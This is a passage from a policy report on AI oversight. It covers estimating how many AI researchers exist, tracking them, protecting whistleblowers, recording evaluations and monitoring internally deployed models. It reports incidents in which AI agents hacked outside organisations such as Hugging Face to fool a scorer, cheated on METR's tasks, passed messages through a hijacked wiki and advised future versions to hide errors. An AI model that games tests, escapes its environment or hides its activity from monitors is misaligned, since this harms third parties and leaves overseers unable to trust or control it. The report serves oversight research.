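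Wrongly accepting 7.4% of 3.27 million people would add about 242,000 false researchers to the count. Schons and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allowed for how rare real researchers are in consultancies. It estimated 1,121 researchers, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165.

The model failed at some of the companies that matter most. It estimated that Anthropic had nine machine learning researchers when the company had about 2,000 employees. Schons and colleagues call this implausibly low. They attribute it to assumptions that suited consultancies and to a lack of CVs for a language model to read, which meant the estimate relied only on keywords. The method also gave low figures for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, though it correctly found many researchers at OpenAI and few or none at the shoe company Crocs.

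Even a correct classification of CVs wouldn't show how good people are at research. Eight companies attempted a three-day research task for the study, and three didn't earn even a conditional recommendation for AI safety work.

Job advertisements show earlier what a company wants to do next, but they are a poor way to count jobs. *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that the anonymous site FirstIn builds from public job boards, listed 749 open positions at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. One of them, for a safety researcher, had been open for 3.2 years. If each advertisement leads to one hire, 749 open positions would mean about 4,500 hires a year if advertisements stay up for two months, but only about 1,500 if they stay up for six.

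All these sources miss most data labellers. Nobody has a dependable worldwide total, and adding up contractors' figures wouldn't produce one. The same person may work through several contractors, and many people who register do little or no work. A regulator would learn more by asking developers how many hours of labelling they bought.

### Estimating the people on no list

When two lists overlap, an analyst can estimate how many people are missing from both. Biologists estimate animal populations this way and call it capture–recapture. Suppose one list has 3,000 names from model reports, another has 2,000 names from professional profiles, and 1,200 people are on both. The first list then contains 60% of the people on the second. If it also contains 60% of everyone, the total is 5,000:

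estimated total = names on list A × names on list B ÷ names on both = 3,000 × 2,000 ÷ 1,200 = 5,000

The lists contain 3,800 different people between them, so the method adds 1,200 whom nobody has seen.

Estimating the number of AI researchers from the overlap between two lists assumes that being on one list makes a person no more likely to be on the other, and that everyone had some chance of appearing. Neither is true of AI researchers. People credited on model reports probably also tend to keep public profiles, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Staff whose employers discourage both may appear on neither list. If the estimate were 5,000 and otherwise correct, 2,000 such staff would bring the true total to 7,000.

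Matching names adds errors in both directions. If the analyst misses 200 real matches because people spell their names in different ways, the estimate rises to 6,000. If the analyst wrongly matches 300 pairs of different people who share a name, it falls to 4,000. A third list from tax or visa records would help, because people can appear in those records even if their employer is secretive, but usually only governments have them.

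### Movement between countries

Stanford HAI uses data from a provider called Zeki, which finds AI authors and inventors through their papers, datasets and models. In 2025 Zeki identified 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. Switzerland had the most for its population, about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants. The data leave out China, so they can't show which country has the most AI researchers.

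They do show movement among the 21 countries they cover. The US net flow (arrivals minus departures) fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These are 12-month averages, apparently of monthly figures, so the 2025 figure would mean a gain of about 310 people a year. India had the largest net loss, 16.9 on the same measure. Even at its peak, the US gain was less than 2% of the number of authors and inventors now in the country.

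Stanford HAI also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in the last year. These figures count only arrivals, while net flow also falls when more people leave. Some of the latest drop may be due to a delay in the data. If Zeki learns of a move only when someone publishes from a new address, some people who moved in 2025 will be counted later.

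The 21 countries' net flows for 2025 add up to almost exactly zero, as they would if the data covered only moves among those countries. A researcher who moved from Beijing to California might therefore be missing from the data, although American and Chinese officials probably care more about such moves than any others.

### Tracking named researchers

Some people want governments to track particular researchers as well as count them. The draft treaty would ban research that brings superintelligence closer, and it justifies tracking researchers on the grounds that there are few enough of them to make it feasible. Each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields. The United States and China could interview people who used to do the banned research, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations, though none of these proposals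 is law anywhere.

The proposal has a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. Monitoring came with a salary, which gave scientists a reason to cooperate. An AI treaty could put thousands of highly paid people out of work, so it would probably need something similar.

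Scher, one of the draft's four authors, estimates that the relevant group numbers in the thousands or tens of thousands. He lists possible checks, including monitoring software on work devices, reviews of papers before publication, sting operations and polygraph tests. He thinks that making the research a crime would by itself cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls this estimate speculative.

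Tracking tens of thousands of people would be a serious intrusion, and most of them would have done nothing wrong. If 20 out of 50,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a screening test that caught 90% of offenders and cleared 95% of everyone else would flag about 2,500 people, of whom 18 would be guilty. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, and that governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression. A treaty would give an authoritarian government a pretext to question scientists it already disliked.

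The draft would also forbid people to publish, teach or fund prohibited research. It exempts applications such as medical diagnosis, but a method that makes training much cheaper could help a hospital and a secret superintelligence project equally. American courts have never settled how far such a ban could go. In 1979 the US government tried to stop The Progressive magazine from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether automatic secrecy for nuclear information violates free speech.

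The draft suggests that the United States could build on its "deemed export" rules, under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it. Researchers on the same team could then need different permissions because of their nationality. People with common names are also more likely to be mistaken for someone on a list.

Automation weakens the case for tracking people even if all of these objections fail. Scher says that most AI research now needs both experts and compute, but will need only compute once AI systems are good enough at research. Copies of an AI system are harder to find than human researchers, although monitoring them raises fewer legal and moral objections. Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a list of people may become obsolete before governments agree on who belongs on it.

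The most defensible way to monitor researchers would be to hold occasional interviews, under an agreement, with the few hundred people who could lead a frontier project. If several of them dropped out of sight at once, that would itself be a warning. Continuous surveillance of tens of thousands of people would cost much more and could still miss a few unknown researchers trying an unusual approach, who would be hard to detect according to the draft.

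### Employees who report what they see

Employees can also report covert projects themselves. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among his ways of finding such projects and considers whistleblowing minimally invasive. Someone working inside knows what the chips are used for, which satellite images and sales records can't show.

Whistleblowers' protection depends on where they live and what they report. In the European Union, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it. In the United States, the SEC protects people who report breaches of securities law and pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

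An Anthropic employee could use the SEC's scheme to report that the company had misled investors. Anthropic's registration statement describes the company's risks over 93 pages, starting with models behaving in unintended ways, so an insider could dispute many claims. But the scheme would not cover an accurate report that a model was dangerous if the company had told investors the truth.

The draft treaty would go much further, protecting contractors, suppliers and family members as well as employees. It would ban retaliation, including canceling visas, void confidentiality agreements that prevent disclosure, and offer asylum. It leaves out rewards because some might see them as paying citizens to betray their own countries.

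Without rewards, staff could have a lot to lose. Anthropic's outstanding share options had a paper value of $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026. Of that, $48.1 billion was in options that had not yet vested because employees still had to meet conditions such as staying at the company. A law that restored people's jobs but not their lost shares would leave many of them with a strong reason to keep quiet.

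Automation also reduces the number of people who could report a secret project. Suppose each person on the project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 92%. If agents do most of the work and only 50 people remain, the chance falls to 22%.

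## Recording what is tested, by whom and with what result

As developers need fewer people, outsiders will depend more on written records. Test results are among the few records that developers regularly publish, but a score is hard to interpret on its own. If a developer announces that its model solved 67% of a set of hacking problems, readers also need to know which version it tested, what tools the model had and how many times the developer tried before getting that figure.

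### Seven fields

A test record is a written account of one evaluation that is complete enough for someone else to judge the result. The table lists the fields a record needs and shows them filled in for the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published on 26 June.

| Field | What the tester should write down | Entry for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | The final version, and another described as "railfree" |
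| Question | The ability or tendency under test | How long a software task the model can complete |
| Tools and effort | The software around the model, its budget and the number of attempts | The tester's own agent software, with access to the model's unedited reasoning |
| Tester | Who ran the test, and who could stop publication | An outside nonprofit; OpenAI had to approve the post |
| Duration | Dates and working time | Not in the published summary |
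| Result | The score, its uncertainty and the scoring rule | Three estimates, from 11.3 hours to more than 270 |
| Omissions | Tests that the tester ran but did not report, and details it withheld | Possibly details that OpenAI considered confidential |

An error in any field can make an accurate score misleading. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, for example, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found a general way around the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix. But AISI was not able to test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Writing "AISI tested the safeguards" in the model's record would therefore be true but misleading, because customers got a different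 version from the one AISI tested.

Companies also overstate what they tested. Stanford HAI found that companies test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then claim broad abilities such as "reasoning". A precise entry in the question field would make the gap between the test and the claim obvious.

The result field often lacks any measure of uncertainty. *Measuring what matters*, a review of 445 language model benchmarks from leading AI conferences, found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores two points higher than another is better or scored higher by chance. The review covered academic papers, not system cards, but system cards also report many benchmark scores, so they probably have the same weakness.

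### Developers, invited outsiders and government institutes

A developer can fill in most of the fields better than anyone else because it has every version of the model, can read the logs and can repeat a test as often as it likes. But it also chooses which results to publish, and it loses money if a bad result delays a release.

Outside testers bring specialist knowledge and think of different ways to probe a model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided power dynamic between these testers and developers, because no uniform rules govern the relationship and the developer decides how much testers see. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and didn't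 change any conclusions because of it. But it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had similar terms.

If a developer can block unfavourable reports from outside evaluators, the public can't know whether the favourable ones are typical, even if the developer never uses that power. The developer could reduce this problem by publishing a list of every outside evaluation it agreed to, including those that never led to a report.

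Government institutes have no product to sell, but they don't necessarily have more power. AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, according to Country News, and a company that disagrees with AISI's findings can release the model anyway.

Secrecy limits outside testing because developers don't want to hand over a model's weights and testers don't want to hand over their questions, which a developer could then train on. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that existing methods did too little to protect both sides, especially the testers. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported a trial of one solution on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both sides approved the code in advance, and the encrypted questions and weights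 were then brought together inside a protected area of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The trial was only a demonstration, using a lightweight model and one set of safety questions, but it weakens one of the better arguments for keeping testers out.

### The best of ten tries

Suppose a model has a true pass rate of 60%, meaning it would solve 60% of an endless supply of similar tasks. A tester gives it 100 tasks. The score will rarely be exactly 60, because luck moves it up or down by a typical amount (the standard deviation):

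√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.049, or about 4.9 percentage points

If the tester runs the test ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the model will appear to solve about 67% of the tasks.

| Tries | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 5 | 66% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 72% |

Companies can report misleading scores without falsifying anything. If two companies have equally good models, and one reports its only try while the other reports its best of ten, the second will match or beat the first more than 90% of the time. Readers who see only the two scores will think the second model is better, but they could correct for this if they knew the number of tries.

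Selective reporting can also hide a model's dangerous abilities. A company that wants to show that its model is bad at hacking could report only the lowest of ten scores, and that lowest score would be about 52% on average. If the company's rules required extra safeguards at 55%, the model would usually be exempt, although its true rate is above the limit.

The calculation assumes that luck plays a part in every task, which is often untrue. If the model always solves 50 of the tasks, always fails 30 and has an even chance on the other 20, its average score is still 60%, but the best of ten tries is only about 63%. Longer tests also narrow this gap. With 1,000 tasks and the original assumptions, the best of ten would be about 62%.

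Testers often have good reason to try several setups. To find the most a model can do, they change its instructions or give it better tools until the score stops rising. The honest way to do this is to pick the best setup on one set of tasks and report its score on a new set. The record should still state how many setups the tester tried.

Outside testers face the opposite temptation, because alarming results get more attention than dull ones. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind says that most papers on scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals) lack basic scientific rigour and interpret "cherry-picked results". Krier works for a company that such papers criticise, but José Orallo, a Cambridge researcher who has worked on evaluation and has no such stake, also thinks the field is in disarray.

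### One test, three measurements

Even a tester who reports everything can end up with several results. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

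METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as trying to score well by exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended on how those attempts were counted.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
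| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

Each of these rules has some merit. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% (four out of six) if the tester leaves out the cheated tasks.

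Counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success measures whether the model can pass by any means, which matters to someone worried about cheating but not to someone who wants working software. Leaving the attempts out can skew the result, because the cheated tasks are not a random sample. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the estimate of 71 hours relies heavily on shorter ones. The top of its interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

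METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones, based on long-term trends and on scores that OpenAI supplied for other benchmarks. That conclusion may well be right, but part of the outside evaluation rested on the developer's own tests.

The same runs produced figures of 270 hours and 11.3 hours, so a company could quote the higher one to impress customers or the lower one to reassure a regulator. METR's standard rule matters because it existed before the test, so METR did not pick it to suit the result. The rule can't remove every doubt, however, because it works only on the cheating that METR detects.

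### When a test reaches the outside world

Tests can also harm people who aren't involved in them, so outsiders have an interest in the testing itself as well as its results. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a set of problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Some of the agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

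| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | The behaviour behind the break-in emerges in OpenAI's research environment |
| 8 July | The main part of the attack begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack peaks |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert |
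| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's own report, as summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). The May date comes from CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the main attack to find out that it was responsible, and during that time it asked Hugging Face about the damage. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

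OpenAI's first public account (OpenAI, 2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion, but also said that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity internally. Readers in July could not have known from it that OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. In *OpenAI hacking fiasco exposes "deeply insufficient" system to protect the public* (Mother Jones, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, said that headlines had exaggerated a contained experiment that "was noted and caught". That was a reasonable reading of what OpenAI had published, but OpenAI had not caught the intrusion. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had also missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings.

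Outsiders could check some of the account. Hugging Face had records from its own systems, and in late July it published an analysis with code and other evidence. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, and they said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

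According to METR and Redwood Research, the agents could already produce the test's answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many people, Bogen included, had thought the agents were looking for the answers, and outsiders would probably never have learned otherwise without the transcripts.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI defined 7–13 July as the period in scope, so the investigation mostly did not cover the two months in which the behaviour developed. OpenAI's own 37-page report covers more time but omits the instructions that researchers gave the agents, so the tools and effort field is incomplete. Those instructions could help to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

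The attack also weakens one of METR's conclusions from June. Twelve days before the main attack began, METR had described OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use as a positive sign about its ability to catch serious misbehaviour. That monitoring then missed a break-in involving about 700 agents. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI used only internally.

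### The breaches Anthropic disclosed

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April. The public therefore learned of some of the tests at least three months after they took place.

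Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner. If so, the tester field matters for safety as well as credibility, because a partner's mistake can turn a company's test into an attack on an uninvolved party. James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, considered both companies' accounts plausible. He told the Harvard Gazette (*When AI goes rogue*, 2026) that publishing them was commendable, but that outsiders could not fully verify the timelines or know whether the companies had left anything out. He added that both had consulted outside security firms. This is some reassurance, although such firms usually report to the company that hires them.

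### AISI's 122 runs

AISI had its own incident between 25 and 28 July, while testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off some safety filters to see the most they could do. Some agents then acted against real people and organisations.

AISI noticed the agents' activity on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. The agents had been active for up to three days by then. AISI began investigating within an hour and went public on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily. It knew of no real harm, partly because a software project's maintainer rejected code that one agent offered.

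AISI recorded more details of the tests than either company did. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19. Judging these figures requires knowing the number of runs. If about 8% of runs go wrong, a tester who does only ten runs has a 43% chance of seeing nothing unusual and might honestly report that the models behaved well.

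AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, refers to 122 attempts on two challenges, while the blog post quoted by Cyber Daily describes one challenge that AISI ran 122 times. This unresolved difference affects any estimate of how often each challenge produced bad behaviour.

Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show off the developers' products, according to Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely because AISI doesn't sell models, its report was embarrassing, and Hugging Face had independently recorded a similar attack two weeks earlier.

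### Could outsiders have found out?

Thorsten Holz, who directs research at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Germany, discussed these events in a *Science* editorial, *Who checks what AI can do?* He argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. He credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which made a similar disclosure, for reporting what happened, but says outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify it.

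Holz is unusually well placed to make this argument because he and an international team developed the test environment OpenAI was using. He knew the test far better than most outsiders but still depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened in it. His connection also gives him a reason to stress OpenAI's mistakes over any weakness in the environment. According to the German wire report *IT-Sicherheitsexperte warnt vor hackenden KI-Modellen*, he told Der Spiegel that OpenAI's team should have noticed the unusual network traffic much sooner. AISI's experience supports him, since traffic was the sign its monitoring picked up.

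He slightly overstates how little outsiders could discover. Hugging Face found the intrusion, stopped it and worked out that an AI agent was responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the public didn't learn whose agent it was for another five days. A victim can therefore discover an attack, but not that it began as a test. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, perhaps nobody would have noticed. An earlier incident suggests how long outsiders could remain unaware. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages, and that OpenAI apparently knew for many months before the public did. Because the agents were editing someone else's website, there was evidence outside OpenAI, but it would have meant little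 to someone who didn't know what they were looking at.

Holz's point about reproducing the events is stronger. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face. AISI's 122 runs are a partial exception, because they showed that an outside institute with its own access to the models can see similar behaviour. Holz is also right about verification, unless the company cooperates. METR and Redwood Research verified a good deal in six days, but only because OpenAI invited them, and only for the period it chose. Outsiders therefore need access, and occasional access after an incident is much less useful than having people inside the company beforehand.

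### Registering tests before they start

Since 2005, leading medical journals have dealt with selective reporting by refusing to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. A drug company can still run ten trials and publish one, but readers can look up the other nine and ask about them.

AI developers could do the same for tests of dangerous abilities, and for any test they intend to cite. Before starting, the developer would send an independent registrar the first four fields of the test record, along with the planned number of runs, the planned dates and the scoring rule. After the test, the developer would add the result. In the example of the model with a true pass rate of 60%, readers would see that ten tries were registered and could take that into account when judging a score of 67%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a registered rule on cheating would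 have settled in advance which of the three estimates was the main one, and METR could still have published the other two.

A register could also have helped Hugging Face. When it found an AI agent in its systems, it could have asked the registrar which companies were running hacking tests that week. There can't have been many, and Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI several days earlier by calling each of them.

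Developers would object that a public register would show rivals what they are building and when they expect to finish. The registrar could keep entries sealed until the model's release, or for a fixed period if the company never releases it. The number of tests is a more serious problem. Developers test their models constantly during training, and registering every small check would produce a huge list that nobody would read, so the duty to register should cover only tests of dangerous abilities and published claims.

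Registration also wouldn't suit exploratory testing, in which a tester notices something odd and follows it up. AISI's most important finding in July was unplanned. Testers should remain free to report such findings but should label them as unplanned, because a pattern spotted afterwards is more likely to be a coincidence than one predicted in advance.

A developer could still run secret tests and register only the ones it expected to go well. In medicine, journals can refuse unregistered trials and regulators can refuse to approve a drug. AI developers publish most test results themselves, so the pressure to register tests would have to come from governments, customers or outside testers giving less weight to unregistered results.

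A register would not cover what happens during a test. After the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that companies also keep systematic logs of misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the most serious cases in depth. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers carry out the investigations, or at least review them. Companies could do all this without a legal duty to report incidents, but each would then decide which cases were serious enough for outsiders to see. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) suggested sending safety-critical information to government, other companies and civil society, rather than relying on publication alone. A company that shared its log in confidence could include details it would leave out of a system card, such as the instructions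 it gave the agents.

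## Models used only inside the company, and assessors who look from within

A system card appears when a company releases a model, so a model that stays inside the company may never have one. Such models are often the most capable. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, the best unreleased models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, explains that a newly trained model needs weeks of further work before release, partly to make it refuse harmful requests and cost less to run. Staff use it in the meantime, often to help build the next one. The wait can be longer than two months, as when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later.

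### Where internal deployment begins and ends

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses "exclusively within" instead, and also requires the system to be in operation, doing tasks and producing value, which excludes tools that engineers are still building.

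The word "exclusively" leaves out any model that customers and staff both use, which matters because staff often get a different version. Kwon and Casper note that researchers at frontier companies often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to edit the company's code or start a training run. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write about "internal AI use" and include any model that a developer uses in its own research, development and operations. This wider definition is more useful for measurement because what a model is allowed to do inside the company matters more than whether the public can also buy a version of it.

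Every definition counts a model used only by staff as internally deployed. Suppose the company then gives the model to a contractor, whose workers use it to check training data. The contractor works for the developer but not within it, so the model arguably still counts as internally deployed under Stix and colleagues' definition but not under Kwon and Casper's. It seems better to ask whose work the model is used for. The deployment is still internal if the contractor uses the model only on the developer's data, but if the contractor also uses it for other clients, the developer has in effect released it, even if only to one company.

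A checkpoint, a copy of a model that engineers save partway through training, is harder to classify. A company might use one to grade the answers of the model that will replace it. The checkpoint is deployed by Kwon and Casper's test of being in operation, since it is doing a job and its mistakes can pass into its successor, but it is also unfinished, which makes it look like development. Charnock and colleagues report that developers use their own models extensively as graders in training. Models can also try to influence their successors without anyone asking them to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

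### Rules that start at release

Product law generally assumes that a company develops something and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. Kwon and Casper argue that AI regulation has inherited this assumption. If a duty begins at release, or at "placing on the market" (in EU law, first supplying a product on the EU market), it may not apply to any of these three models. No customer receives the staff-only model. The contractor receives a tool for the developer's own work, so the company can argue that it has supplied nothing to the market. The checkpoint isn't a product, and the company may delete it once the successor is ready.

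Two American measures from June 2026 have this gap. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme that lets the government test powerful models for up to 30 days before developers release them to trusted partners. A model with no planned release has no date from which to count back the 30 days. The order mentions models "under development", but the America First Policy Institute finds it unclear whether that means the government can test them. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to a reportedly leaked version of the department's letter, the controls named only those two models, not their successors. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore have moved to a stronger unreleased model, and some reports said that a successor to Mythos finished training later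 that month. The department lifted or eased the controls within three weeks.

Other rules do reach inside the company, at least on paper. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper studied four frameworks as they stood in January 2026 and were less reassured:

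- The EU's AI Act seems to cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, and it exempts only systems meant purely for scientific research. But a company owes a detailed report on a general-purpose model only when it places the model on the market.
- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use explicitly, but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined.
- A bill in the US Congress would let officials demand code, data and weights. It would penalise companies only over systems they release, and officials would first have to know which company to ask.

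The timing of disclosure is a problem even where the law is clear. California requires frontier developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A company can use a model internally for two months and release it between two summaries. Companies also change internal models more freely than public ones, because no customer depends on a stable version. A model that engineers update every week goes through about 13 versions in a quarter, and the California law doesn't define which changes require a new disclosure.

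A broad reading of "deploy" therefore has limited effect, because officials can't apply it to a model they have never heard of. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It has never released a model, and the institute says the US government has no visibility into it.

The institute wants companies to disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or beats their own best on a classified set of hacking tests. The government could add this to the voluntary scheme, require companies to give agencies access, or settle for regular reports that include test scores and the compute devoted to unreleased models. The disclosure rule would cover models used only by staff, copies held by contractors and training checkpoints, provided that they are good at hacking. It would miss a mediocre model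 with permission to start training runs. A company would also have to disclose repeatedly during a single training run, as each checkpoint beat the last, so officials would need to set a minimum improvement between disclosures.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Both companies now report on how they monitor their internal agents, and Charnock and colleagues collect the main figures. OpenAI has said that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of traffic and that its monitors are better than employees at raising problems. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

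A monitoring coverage figure can mislead if the total is incomplete. If a company leaves test traffic out of the total, it can truthfully report 99.9% coverage while monitoring none of its tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, developers don't disclose what fraction of all internal agent activity they monitor.

Anthropic has published more about its weak points. It reports that its monitors catch over 80% of harmful behaviour in its own tests, and that its training monitor reliably detected about 90% of known ways of cheating. In a much harsher test, which Anthropic considers unrealistic, about 40% of the cheats were not rated serious. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises the flagged activity and people review it. It also acknowledges that it sometimes changes its filters without checking whether they now miss more.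 These stages could matter as much as the first. For example, if monitors flag 80% of harmful actions and later filters wrongly discard a quarter of those, people see only 60% of the harmful actions.

Outside reviewers have also examined parts of these systems from inside the companies. METR did this at Anthropic, and METR and Redwood Research did it together at OpenAI. The reviewers found gaps in coverage at both companies.

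### The case for assessors inside the company

Until this year, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes how the company gave outside groups early versions to test from GPT-4 onwards, and how for GPT-5 these groups examined areas such as deception, hacking and long unsupervised tasks. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether the company's monitors are watching its agents or how long an alert waits before someone reads it.

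Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They argue that the risks of internal use depend on the live set-up, including the tasks and permissions given to agents. A company could copy that set-up for remote testers, but they would struggle to verify that the copy matched the original, which changes all the time. Evaluators who already know the systems could also start investigating an incident without first negotiating access.

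Working on site also has a security advantage, because visiting assessors can use company laptops that never leave the building, while remote testers need login credentials that can be stolen. Regulators in other industries already work on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and a federal banking regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks.

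Companies worry that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. An evaluator under those restrictions could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to move straight to a rival. But few people can do this work, and a waiting period would put some of them off.

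A company that gives assessors inside access creates evidence that courts may later order it to hand over, a risk it could avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues admit that voluntary assessments could expose well-meaning companies to this risk and shield the rest. Contracts can reduce the risk, but only requiring every developer to allow assessments would remove the advantage of refusing.

Money and staff also limit these assessments. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site for their investigation of the Hugging Face attack but needed six. The AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in usage fees.

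The design of an assessment comes down to seven questions, and Charnock and colleagues recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; whether models are aligned (behave as their developers intend) | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as staff who do similar work; the company gives its reasons for any refusal |
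| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
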